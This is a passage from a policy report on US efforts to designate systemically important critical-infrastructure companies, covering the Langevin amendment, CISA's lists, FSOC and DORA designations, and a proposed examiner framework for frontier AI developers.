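- identify its critical assets, suppliers, software and services;
- name the outside companies behind those dependencies;
- describe how it manages the risks from its suppliers;
- pass on any documented security measures its suppliers had taken to keep critical services running.

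The government would have combined these reports to find technologies and services that many designated companies shared. For instance, if forty of them used the same program to manage their networks, a foreign intelligence service could reach all forty by compromising the company that made it. Each company would know that it used the program, but finding out how many others did would require all the reports.

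In return, the director of national intelligence would have had to warn companies of threats within five days, or within 24 hours if a threat was imminent, the same deadlines as in the Solarium draft. The director would have been allowed to withhold information for national security reasons, but the amendment dropped the draft's requirement to review each such decision every three months. Designated companies would also have had priority for CISA's voluntary services and for help after an attack.

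The amendment put off the question of security standards. It would have created a council of federal agencies, led jointly by CISA's director and the National Cyber Director. The council would have developed performance goals as guidance, tried to make existing regulations consistent, and studied benchmarks that could serve as a common minimum for designated companies. It could not have made the goals or benchmarks binding.

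Langevin's amendment reached the House floor as amendment 554 on July 14, 2022. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022) lists it in a batch of more than 100 amendments that Adam Smith, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, offered together. Friedman (2022) reported the next day, in *House passes major defense policy bill*, that the House had added the provision and passed the bill.

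The House passed the bill 329 to 101, but the vote is weak evidence of support for the tier because members were voting on the entire year's defense policy. The amendment's inclusion in a batch of amendments suggests that few members objected strongly to it at that stage, since the House leadership had no obvious reason to put a seriously contested amendment there.

### How far the bills moved from the Solarium draft

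| | Solarium's later draft | King, S. 2491 | Katko, H.R. 5491 | Langevin's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 120 companies, up to 180 after four years | None | None | 200 companies, up to 300 after four years |
| Duties | Security standards, yearly certificate, supplier reports | None, only a study of possible duties | None | Reports on suppliers and other dependencies |
| Support | Intelligence within 5 days or 24 hours, priority help, liability shield | None, only a study of possible support | Priority for CISA's resources and for security clearances | Intelligence within 5 days or 24 hours, priority help |
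| Secrecy of the list | Names public; the secretary may classify the rest | No rule | Only for people who need it for official work | No rule |
| Appeal | To the department, then a federal court in Washington | None | 30 days to send CISA information, no court appeal | To the department, then a federal court in Washington |
| Enforcement | Government assessments and civil penalties | None | None | None |

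Langevin's amendment is the closest to the Solarium draft, and its drafters did not fully adapt the language they reused. The amendment designates companies, but its appeals clause refers to designated facilities, systems and assets. Read literally, the clause would also let a company ask the secretary to reverse a court's final judgment.

The liability shield disappeared along with the mandatory standards it depended on. That left a much smaller bargain, in which a company would file reports in return for warnings and priority help. The amendment also contained no penalty for a company that failed to report.

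### The banks' objections

On July 29, 2022, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute wrote to the leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, asking them to keep Langevin's provision out of the final defense act. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Senate to reject establishment of duplicative 'systemically important' designation* (2022) noted that large banks were likely to be among the designated companies.

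The banks complained that the provision would add another layer of reporting, according to Banking Dive, and LexBlog summarized their view that it repeated rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. They also argued that the government could already designate important companies, and that another designation would not close the gaps in how the government protected them.

Montgomery answered that the amendment treated existing regulation as the standard for an industry. The text is narrower, because its rule on duplicate reports, much like the one in the Solarium draft, covered only reports. The secretary, rather than the banks or their regulators, would decide whether an existing report was good enough.

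A large bank may already tell its regulators which technology companies it relies on. If those filings covered most of what CISA wanted, the bank would not have had to write a new report. It could have faced a second report if the filings left out the software components that CISA needed to trace shared weaknesses, but the extra work would probably have been modest, and far less than for a company with no security regulator. Montgomery therefore had the stronger argument about duplication, even though he overstated what the clause did.

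In their letter, quoted in Nextgov's *Banking Groups Urge Senators to Reject NDAA Provision as Harmful to Cybersecurity*, the banks also warned that details of a firm's critical systems and suppliers would give attackers a "roadmap" if they were leaked or stolen. The banks added that the provision did not specify how CISA would use, share or protect the information.

Montgomery dismissed this concern. In Nextgov's *Finance Sector Deals Latest Blow to Cyber Solarium Construct Teetering in NDAA*, he asked whether the Bank Policy Institute would also tell people not to pay taxes because someone might hack the Internal Revenue Service. His comparison shows that the government can't avoid holding sensitive data, but it doesn't address the danger of combining that data. One person's tax return reveals little about anyone else. Supplier reports from 200 companies, however, would have been useful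 to both CISA and a spy because together they would show which few suppliers an attacker should target.

The text also gave the banks reason to worry. The reporting rules had to ensure the security of information obtained "by" a designated company. The drafters presumably meant "from", but as written the clause did not cover the reports CISA held. Langevin's amendment also lacked the legal protection that the Solarium draft had given such reports. Even Katko's bill had protected the information an owner submitted about its designation.

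Congress could have corrected these flaws in a few sentences without abandoning the provision. Better legal protection would have prevented some disclosures but would not have stopped a capable intruder, so CISA would also have needed to limit what it collected, store the most revealing analysis separately and restrict who could see it.

The banks seem to have been more concerned about what would happen to their data than about duplicate requirements. Nextgov asked a banking industry source how the provision could both repeat existing requirements and force banks to submit new information. The source said the opposition ultimately came from uncertainty about how CISA would use the data and whether adversaries might obtain it.

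Montgomery accepted that the amendment was only a partial attempt and said it would have been best to include all the benefits and burdens. But he doubted that a fuller version would have won over the industry's lobbyists, since they had not supported earlier ones. The banks' record supports him, since they had criticized the commission's proposal in May 2021, when it still included a liability shield.

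### Software companies and the cloud

BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, objected to the complexity the amendment would add. Its policy director, Henry Young, told Nextgov that the amendment was well intentioned but would create another category of company and more requirements. He wanted Congress to simplify existing rules so that organizations could spend less effort on compliance.

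The amendment addressed this problem. It would have required the new council to look for ways to remove duplicate and conflicting regulations, and the secretary to work with other regulators to eliminate duplicate reports. But the council would also have looked for gaps in regulation and drafted legislation to close them. A software company subject to few security rules could reasonably conclude that the council was more likely to add rules than to simplify existing ones.

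The dispute was sharpest over cloud providers, which rent computing power and storage to other companies. Obama's 2013 order had barred the department from designating commercial information technology. In April 2022, Langevin and other lawmakers were considering whether cloud providers should count as critical infrastructure, because so many companies depend on them. PubKGroup's *Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers* named Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the services under discussion.

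None of the three bills repeated the 2013 exemption, and none mentioned cloud providers by name. The government could therefore have designated Amazon or Microsoft if their services met the criteria, but the bills did not require it to. Even if the secretary had left them out, CISA could have learned from the supplier reports under Langevin's amendment how many designated companies used each cloud provider.

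Technology companies had opposed parts of the Solarium program before. According to Nextgov, the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, had helped keep related recommendations for defense contractors out of the fiscal year 2021 defense act. Nextgov found the industry's opposition to Langevin's amendment unsurprising, since the amendment might have led to rules for lightly regulated companies.

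Montgomery argued that the banks' position was harder to understand, because banks depend on cloud providers, water systems and satellites that have less security oversight than they do. A bank can protect its own computers well and still have to close its branches when a supplier fails. The tier could have helped banks by revealing weaknesses outside their control. That is a good argument for including cloud providers, but a weaker one for collecting detailed new reports from banks, beyond the names of the suppliers they share.

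### How the provision disappeared

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its own defense bill on July 18, 2022, four days after the House vote, without Langevin's provision. The banks sent their letter eleven days later, so it cannot be why the committee left the provision out. The provision could still have survived at that point, because the House and Senate had not yet agreed on a common text.

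The House and Senate negotiated the final text without a formal conference committee and attached it to an unrelated bill, H.R. 7776, with an explanatory statement in place of the usual conference report, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The House approved the agreement by 350 to 80 on December 8 and the Senate by 83 to 11 on December 15. President Biden signed the act, which did not contain the tier, on December 23.

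The official explanation of the agreement does little to show why. When the negotiators dropped a House provision, the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Material Statement Submitted by Mr. Smith of Washington* (2022) typically describes the provision in a sentence, notes that the Senate had nothing similar, and states that the agreement does not include it. For example, it gives no reason for dropping a House provision on the oversight of credit unions' service providers.

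Smith described the rule behind such decisions in the December 8 debate (Congressional Record, *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023*, 2022). A provision outside the armed services committees' jurisdiction could go into the act only if the committees responsible for its subject agreed. Smith said "you have got to get all four," meaning Democrats and Republicans in both the House and the Senate.

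Because Langevin's amendment would have changed the Homeland Security Act, it needed the agreement of the leading Democrat and Republican on each chamber's homeland security committee. Any one of these four could have stopped it, even if the other three and a majority of the House supported it.

The public record does not show who objected. The Senate homeland security committee seems a likelier obstacle than its House equivalent, though the evidence is circumstantial. The Senate committee had removed a weaker version of the tier from King's bill, probably well before December, and the banks had sent their letter to its leaders. Katko, the leading Republican on the House committee, wanted a law on the subject but had argued against going beyond voluntary cooperation.

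The people involved offered more definite explanations. Montgomery said industry lobbyists had been "consistently unhelpful", and Nextgov described industry as tearing down cybersecurity policy faster than Congress could build it. The letter and the trade groups' statements show that industry opposed the amendment, but not that its opposition changed the mind of anyone whose agreement the amendment needed.

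The evidence of a political dispute is stronger for Katko's bill. Clarke publicly rejected its central choice, which was to identify companies without setting their obligations, and the bill never left the subcommittee she chaired.

Although these bills failed, the same Congress was willing to impose some cybersecurity duties on private companies. Members of both parties passed the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Clarke attributed its passage to a compromise with industry that gave CISA the information it needed without needlessly burdening the victims of attacks. Supporters of the tier never reached a similar compromise on which information CISA should collect and how the agency should protect it.

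Langevin spoke in favor of the final defense act on December 8 and did not mention the lost amendment. He and Katko both left Congress at the end of that year, so the proposal lost its two main sponsors in the House. CISA was already identifying systemically important companies, without waiting for a law, when Langevin drafted his amendment.

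## Government lists of the most important companies made without a new law

The executive branch can list the companies that matter most to the country without asking Congress, and it has begun four such lists since 2013, under three presidents. A president can tell federal agencies which companies to help first, but only Congress can give those agencies new powers over companies or protect companies from lawsuits. As a result, none of the lists could provide the whole Solarium bargain.

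| List | Who ordered it | Test for inclusion | What it offered listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 9 list, 2013 | President Obama | A cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects | Confidential notice and faster security clearances |
| Primary systemically important entities, 2021 | CISA's director | Economic centrality, network centrality and dominance in national critical functions | No rewards or penalties |
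| Systemically important entities, 2024 | President Biden | Disruption or malfunction could do cascading national harm | Priority for federal information and resources |
| Companies for talks, 2026 | CISA | A vital function, plus evidence of adversaries' interest | Meetings and assessments |

### The section 9 list of 2013

President Obama ordered the first list on February 12, 2013, in Executive Order 13636, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*. Section 9 gave the secretary of homeland security 150 days to identify infrastructure where "a cybersecurity incident could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects" on public health or safety, economic security or national security. "Catastrophic" is a stricter standard than the "debilitating" harm in the 2001 definition, although a catastrophe in a single region was enough. The secretary had to consult industry,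 apply "consistent, objective criteria" and update the list every year, with no limit on its length.

He did bar the secretary from listing "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services". That clearly rules out an office software package or a public email service. It less clearly rules out computing power that a cloud provider rents to businesses, which is a service rather than a product and is not sold to consumers. The exclusion covers products and services rather than technology companies, so it is somewhat narrower than the exemption for the whole technology sector that Jhangiani and Kennis criticized. Still, a commercial program could not be listed even if hundreds of listed companies relied on it. An AI lab's chatbot, sold to the public by subscription, would also have been hard to list under this exclusion.

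Being listed changed little for a company. A large electricity company, for example, would have received a confidential notice explaining why it was listed, and could have asked the department to reconsider. Its employees' applications for security clearances would have been processed before those of other companies' employees. The Department of Energy would have reported to the president each year on how much listed companies in its sector participated in a voluntary program. The program promoted the Cybersecurity Framework, a set of security practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was developing with industry.

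Regulators had to take the list into account when they judged whether their existing security rules were good enough. If the rules fell short, regulators were to propose improvements, but the order gave them no new authority. A listed company with no security regulator did not have to do anything in response to being listed.

Four years later, in a 2017 executive order, President Trump told the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department, the FBI and other agencies to identify powers and capabilities they could use to support companies on the section 9 list. Homeland Security had 180 days to report its findings and recommendations to the president, according to *President Issues Executive Order to Strengthen Cybersecurity of Federal Networks*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

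### CISA's list of 2021

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, started another list in 2021, while Katko's bill was before the House. CISA called the companies on it "primary systemically important entities", or "Pisces" for short. Easterly said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the agency was choosing them by "economic centrality, network centrality and logical dominance in the national critical functions", according to ExecutiveGov's *Jen Easterly*.

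A company is economically central, roughly, if many others buy from it or sell through it, and central to a network if much of the network's traffic passes through its systems. Dominance in a function presumably means few other companies could do the same job if the company stopped. A payment processor with a few thousand employees and a low public profile might score high on all three.

The 2013 test required officials to imagine a cyberattack and estimate the damage. Easterly's criteria are instead based on a company's position, which an analyst can partly work out from data on sales and connections. Her criteria are also likely to identify technology companies, because so many other businesses depend on their products. Obama's exclusion covered only infrastructure identified under section 9, so it would not have prevented CISA from putting technology companies on its own list.

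The criteria depended on CISA's framework of critical functions, which was not well understood outside the agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2022 that most of the people it interviewed in government and industry were not involved with the framework, did not know about it or were unclear about its goals. Companies would have found it hard to dispute or correct a ranking based on it.

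Easterly said she hoped Congress would pass a law. She conceded that without one, CISA could not give companies incentives to meet security standards or penalize those that neglected their defenses. PubKGroup's *CISA working on identifying critical infrastructure in advance of legislation* also noted that only an act of Congress could attach "benefits and burdens" to being on the list.

### National Security Memorandum 22

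On April 30, 2024, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), usually known as National Security Memorandum 22, made the list a standing task for CISA. It requires CISA's director to regularly identify organizations that control infrastructure whose "disruption or malfunction" could cause "nationally significant and cascading" harm to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Biden called them systemically important entities, the name in Langevin's amendment.

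This test covers failures from any cause, whereas the 2013 order covered only cyber incidents. "Malfunction" also includes corrupted results, as CISA's definition of critical functions does. But a disaster confined to one region no longer qualifies unless it matters nationally.

CISA was to build the list using information from the sector risk management agencies. Each agency would assess the risks in its own sector and could nominate companies, and CISA would add a study of cross-sector risks. The agencies' draft assessments were due in late October 2024. In November, *CISA Working to Identify Systemically Important Entities* (Smith, 2024) reported that CISA's National Risk Management Center was still analyzing which organizations belonged on the list. David Mussington, who led CISA's infrastructure security work, said the aim was to ensure that the government knew who was responsible for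 key assets and that national policy and the sector agencies supported them.

Biden kept the list secret and did not specify how many entities it should include. He also stated that it would satisfy the requirement for a section 9 list. The memorandum's passage on these entities does not repeat the exclusion for information technology, and that passage alone would let CISA include a software company or an AI lab. But because the new list also satisfies the section 9 requirement, CISA's lawyers might conclude that the old exclusion still applies, and the memorandum does not settle the question.

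Listed companies could expect priority when agencies shared information about risks or provided "other operational resources". Regulators were to consider the list "where appropriate". Biden also wanted the intelligence agencies to keep a record of their contacts with listed companies, including the date and nature of each. The record might have shown whether the companies were getting useful warnings, but he set no deadline for warning them and no minimum level of help.

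### Whether the memorandum and its office survive

National Security Memorandum 22 is probably still formally in force. The Congressional Research Service discussed it in a March 2026 review of infrastructure policy and did not report that anyone had rescinded it. Three months later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), President Trump rescinded a 1990 directive and a 2022 Biden memorandum, both on the security of the government's own most sensitive computer systems. The rescission clause does not mention National Security Memorandum 22. This is weak evidence, since NSPM-12 deals with a different subject, but it does show that the administration named a Biden memorandum when it wanted to end one.

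In practice, the Trump administration has moved away from much of what Biden ordered. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security directed federal bodies to hand most of their infrastructure risk management work to the states. A few days later, Trump signed an executive order that gave state and local governments more responsibility for preparedness and required the national security advisor to write the detailed policies. Those policies were still unavailable a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service.

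Biden had also asked the department to review the legal framework for its meetings with industry and propose changes within a year. The department abolished the framework instead. In July 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reported that the department had proposed a replacement. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in its guide, *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements*, that it was unclear whether the memorandum's requirements would continue under Trump, but suggested that companies might still want to prepare for them.

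Biden gave CISA until April 30, 2025, to set up an Office of the National Coordinator. The office would be the single point of contact for the sector agencies and would manage the work of identifying and supporting systemically important entities. Federal News Network's *CISA establishing ‘systemically important entities’ office* reported that CISA was creating an office specifically for these companies. The deadline for the coordinator's office fell about three months into Trump's second term, and CISA has since used another body to choose the companies it most wants to talk to. The office may still exist, but there is little sign that it directs the work.

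### From sectors to "crown jewels"

In 2026, CISA began to focus less on whole sectors and more on the particular assets and systems that adversaries are most likely to attack. Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, called these the "crown jewels" of critical infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. They could include connections in the power grid, communications networks, transportation systems and health care databases.

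Andersen argued that no agency can examine all the thousands of companies in a sector such as energy. A short list of systems, he said, gives CISA a "tangible attack surface", meaning a set of possible entry points small enough to manage and worth spending money on. He also planned to bring in equipment manufacturers, so that a port or a water utility would not need an expert on every product it runs.

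The agency made this emphasis official on October 26, 2026, in a ten-page strategy called "CISA 2030". Its objectives include strengthening the nation's most important infrastructure and coordinating intelligence for infrastructure operators. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* that the strategy largely reaffirms the agency's existing roles.

The sectors remain, and the sector risk management agencies still take part when CISA approaches a company. But CISA has changed how it decides where to begin.

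### The hundred companies

On November 17, 2026, Andersen said CISA had identified about 100 companies for talks about strengthening their systems. He described the selection to Starks:

1. A body drawn from several parts of government, the Homeland Defense Working Group, identified companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and the infrastructure the military depends on.
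2. CISA compared those companies with five to six years of intelligence on what foreign adversaries seemed to value. This included the networks where they had "pre-positioned", which means gaining access and keeping it quietly for later use, and where they were spending their research and development budgets.

Companies that appeared in both sets became the targets for what Andersen called "initial engagement".

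Using intelligence departs from the Solarium draft, under which the secretary would have considered only the consequences of a failure. Suppose one factory makes most of the country's supply of a chemical for treating drinking water. It would pass the first step but fail the second if the intelligence agencies had no sign of foreign interest in the factory or its suppliers, however much damage a shutdown would do. A telephone company with a similar score for importance would pass both steps if hackers had spent years inside its network.

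This is a sensible way for an agency with few staff to choose which companies to visit first, but it would be a poor way to decide which ones carry permanent legal duties. The intelligence covers only what the agencies detected, so the list could omit a company that an adversary had penetrated unnoticed. Evidence reaching back to 2020 or 2021 also favors long-standing targets over companies that have become important recently, though research spending may give some earlier warning of new interests. Accidents can also happen at companies in which no foreign government has taken an interest.

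Andersen said CISA also wants to speak with firms beyond the hundred companies that those companies depend on, as in his example of a port and its energy and telecommunications providers. Ideally, he said, the talks would include the suppliers of a company's information technology, its cybersecurity services and the computers that control its physical equipment. Each of the hundred could therefore lead CISA to several more. A supplier could join the talks this way even if it had failed one of the two steps.

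CISA has not named any of the companies on the list, so no AI company is publicly known to be on it. Andersen regards AI as something that critical infrastructure produces rather than as infrastructure itself, which makes it less likely that a lab was chosen for its models. An AI company that also runs large data centers or communications networks could have qualified for those. The section 9 list and the 2024 list were also confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether either included an AI lab.

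### What a list is worth without duties or support

In September 2024 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) criticized Biden's approach in a report for CSC 2.0, the project that continues the Solarium Commission's work. FDD objected that the memorandum left out the "benefits and burdens" for the companies identified. It wanted the next administration and Congress to specify what intelligence the companies would receive and what minimum security they would have to maintain.

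The criticism is slightly too strong, since Biden did promise listed companies some priority, but the history of the earlier lists mostly supports it. The 2017 order told agencies to look for ways to help companies that the government had already been listing for four years. Easterly could neither reward nor penalize the companies on her list. This record is consistent with Representative Clarke's complaint in 2022 that no earlier list had improved security as much as its creators hoped.

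GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), the most detailed government audit, examined the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, under which CISA keeps the list of vital assets that Congress required in 2007. The list covers systems and assets, many of them nominated by states, rather than companies. After 2009, officials judged each nomination by four kinds of harm: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and damage to national security. In May 2021 the list contained 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top category, according to the Congressional Research Service.

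MeriTalk reported that nine of the 12 CISA officials and all 10 infrastructure stakeholders the auditors interviewed questioned the program's relevance and usefulness. Some doubted that the criteria for adding assets were still relevant. Some states had stopped sending nominations, citing the cost and difficulty of the work, and several said they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed.

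This list did come with support, since the government used it to help decide which states received preparedness grants, but the people involved were still not convinced that it was useful. The audit therefore suggests that adding duties and support would not make a list useful if the people using it doubt its criteria. It is weaker evidence about the company lists, which had different criteria and a different purpose, and GAO did too few interviews to settle the question even for the list of assets.

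The 2026 talks offer some evidence that a list can be useful without a new law. Andersen told Starks that they had been productive so far. Many included an assessment called CI-Fortify, which covers how a company would isolate its vital systems during an attack and recover afterward. Companies apparently agreed to the assessment without a legal duty or a liability shield. It could be more useful than another general warning to a company that has never planned to run its equipment cut off from outside networks.

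But Andersen runs the program, and he described the quality of the conversations without saying how many companies had changed their systems or spent more on security. The companies most willing to talk may also be the ones that already take security seriously. CISA cannot compel the others to cooperate, and after its budget cuts it has less to offer those that do.

Even without a new law, a small agency can use a list to decide which companies to call first. This helps the government more than the companies, and it depends on the agency having staff to make the calls. It falls well short of what the Solarium Commission wanted, since a company can decline the assessment, or accept it and do nothing about the findings.

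The effects of the lists are hard to measure because the lists are secret. Outside researchers cannot compare listed companies with similar ones that CISA left off, and GAO could do so only if someone recorded what each company did after CISA approached it. Andersen has described the first hundred companies partly as a way to learn "what works and what doesn't". CISA plans to begin reviewing its services within 60 days of publishing the new strategy and to report on its progress after a year, so a fuller official account may come in late 2027.

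## What designating individual firms has done in financial regulation

Financial regulators publish the names of the firms they designate, so outsiders can see what happened to each one. This makes finance the closest evidence of how the tier might work. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), the counterpart of the Solarium draft's council, has designated four companies for the kind of supervision described here, and none is still designated. The European Union began later, in 2025, and named 19 technology companies at once.

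### How the council designates a firm

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, two years after the government rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG). AIG's collapse could have brought down unaffiliated banks that bank regulators thought were sound. The treasury secretary chairs the council, and most of its ten voting members head federal financial regulators.

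Section 113 of the act lets the council place a "nonbank financial company", such as an insurer or a large lender, under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. FSOC (2023) summarizes the test as whether a company's "material financial distress or activities" could threaten the country's financial stability. A firm can therefore qualify because its failure would hurt others, or because its size and connections make it dangerous even while it is healthy. At least 85 percent of the firm's revenue or assets must be financial, so the council could not use this power on a software company, however many banks relied on it.

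Designation takes several steps:

1. The council votes on a proposed designation. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the treasury secretary.
2. The company receives a written explanation and has 30 days to ask for a hearing.
3. The council votes again, with the same majority required.
4. The company has 30 days to sue. A judge may overturn the decision only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the council did not reason its way to it properly.

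The council must reconsider each designation at least once a year.

A designated company has to meet stricter standards for capital, cash reserves and risk management, and write a plan for an orderly bankruptcy. Business Insurance (2016) also lists heightened reporting and stress tests, which estimate whether a firm would survive a severe downturn. The law offers the company nothing in return. Designated firms did not act as if they wanted the cheaper loans that some critics expected them to get from investors who saw designation as a promise of a government rescue.

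### Four designations and four exits

| Company | Designated | Released | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after it sold most of its businesses |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court order |

GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, is the clearest case of a company changing its business. It sold large parts of its operations, relied less on short-term borrowing and cut its assets by more than half. The council concluded that GE Capital no longer posed the threat it had identified in 2013.

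AIG had also shrunk a great deal since the crisis, but the council was divided over releasing it. Prudential was still one of the country's largest insurers when the council released it. The council's assessment of Prudential had changed more than the company had. Most of the council's members had also changed, because President Trump's appointees had by then replaced President Obama's.

The council has not designated a firm since MetLife, a gap of more than a decade according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

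### What MetLife's lawsuit decided

MetLife was the largest life insurer in the United States. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, the council designated MetLife because its distress could spread through two "channels": firms that MetLife owed money might suffer losses, and MetLife might have to sell investments so fast that prices fell for everyone else.

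MetLife was the only one of the four designated firms to sue. On March 30, 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rescinded its designation in a two-page order, *MetLife Ruling* (2016). In her opinion, unsealed a week later, she agreed that MetLife was eligible for designation but called the process "fatally flawed", according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016).

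Collyer found that the council had broken its own published standards. It had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but instead assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. It also hadn't properly estimated the losses that other firms would suffer. Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016) describes a further ground, that the council failed to weigh what designation would cost MetLife. On this point, Collyer relied on a recent Supreme Court decision about the costs of environmental regulation.

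The first ground is fairly narrow, because the council could have avoided it by publishing different standards or explaining why it had changed them. The ruling on costs is broader, because it would require an agency to show that a designation's benefits justify its costs. That is hard to show when the benefit is a slightly lower chance of a rare disaster.

Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said the decision left MetLife with even less oversight than before the financial crisis, according to Lincoln Daily News' *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious': U.S. judge*. The government appealed, but the next administration dropped the appeal in January 2018. No higher court has ruled on Collyer's reasoning, and other judges can reject it.

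While the case was pending, MetLife said it might break up its business to shed the designation. It spun off much of its American retail business in 2017, more than a year after winning in court, so it must have had other reasons too.

### The rules in 2026

Section 113 has stayed the same, but the council's guidance on using it has changed with administrations. In 2019 the council committed to addressing risky activities across a market before designating any individual firm. It also promised to weigh costs against benefits and assess a firm's likelihood of distress. It withdrew those commitments in 2023.

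On March 25, 2026, the council voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). In *Back to the Future* (2026), Debevoise expects the change to make the path to designation longer and narrower. KPMG (2026) describes a new "off-ramp", under which the council could identify steps a company could take to reduce the risk it poses. The public had until May 14 to comment. The 2023 guidance applies until the council adopts a replacement.

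The off-ramp could work well if companies believe the council will designate them, because they then have a reason to fix the problem first. After a decade without a designation, a company might reasonably decide to wait.

### Europe's list of technology providers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, sets computer security rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It also lets financial regulators directly oversee the technology companies those firms depend on. This power is closer to the Solarium proposal than FSOC's is, because regulators choose companies based on the damage a technical failure would do rather than on their finances.

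The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly designate critical technology providers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities started with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then judged each provider by four criteria: how much its failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

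A provider has six weeks to object before its designation becomes final. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists several exemptions, including for companies that supply only their own corporate group. A provider that the authorities have not designated may ask to be. The drafters evidently thought some companies might want the status, perhaps because it would reassure banks choosing a supplier.

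The authorities published the first list on November 18, 2025. Its 19 companies include cloud providers, data center and network operators, and financial technology specialists, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on that first list. Google trains frontier models, but the authorities designated its European cloud business, not its AI laboratory. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their clouds. If a bank used Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, the authorities would directly oversee Amazon, which runs the servers, but not Anthropic. Labs could be added as banks rely more on AI, since the authorities have to update the list every year and the four criteria don't exclude them.

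One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each provider, and the provider pays for it. The authority can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A provider that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months.

The recommendations do not bind the provider, which has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. If it refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or stop using the service. This threat is powerful against a small supplier but less credible against a large cloud provider, because thousands of financial firms could not move their systems elsewhere quickly. Direct oversight is only about a year old, so it is too early to tell whether it has made any provider more secure.

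### How far the lessons carry over

Experience in financial regulation supports the Solarium Commission's view that companies are more likely to accept duties that come with support. The strongest comparison is with eight "financial market utilities", firms that clear and settle payments and trades, which FSOC designated in 2012 under a different part of the Dodd-Frank Act. They too came under stricter supervision, but designation also allowed them to hold accounts at the Federal Reserve and borrow from it in an emergency, and none of them sued.

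The comparison is imperfect because regulators already supervised these utilities closely, so designation changed less for them than it would have for an insurer. Banks' opposition to the 2022 amendment also shows that an offer of support does not always persuade companies. Priority for CISA's voluntary services is worth much less than access to central bank money in a crisis.

The MetLife ruling matters most for how Congress would write the law. Because the Solarium draft leaves likelihood out of the test, a company could not easily argue that the secretary of homeland security should have assessed it. Congress could likewise prevent the argument about costs by specifying whether they count. The secretary would still have to explain why one company made the list and a similar one did not. That would be difficult if the reasons came from classified intelligence, as some of CISA's reasons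 for choosing a hundred companies do.

When GE Capital shrank to escape designation, the public arguably got what it wanted, because smaller lenders can fail without causing others to fail. Shrinking this way would achieve little in most infrastructure. If a pipeline company sold its main line, the region would still depend on the same pipe. A law that designates systems and assets would have an advantage here, because the pipe could stay designated under its new owner.

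The harms also differ. A financial firm does damage by running out of money, and regulators can guard against that by making it hold more capital, which absorbs losses of any kind. No single reserve protects a company against theft or sabotage. A lab could be highly profitable on the day someone copied its model weights, and a stress test of its finances would not measure that risk. FSOC's record is therefore better evidence of how companies and courts respond to designation than of whether designation would improve security.

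### Examiners inside AI developers

On-site examination, another part of financial regulation, has attracted more interest in AI policy. At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site all year, with access to internal systems and staff. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy document that circulated in Washington in November, would put a team of federal examiners inside the companies developing the most advanced AI models. It cites the oversight of major financial firms and nuclear power plants as precedents.

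The document lists no author, agency or organization. It reads like a political platform rather than a draft law, and its chances are hard to judge without a known sponsor.

Under the framework, federal agencies and the Energy Department's national laboratories would first define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and publish both within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Examiners would then review a company's safeguards while it was still building a model. With full access to the company's facilities and models, they would test whether the safeguards matched the risk and protected the model from theft and misuse. They would stay out of content moderation and business decisions.

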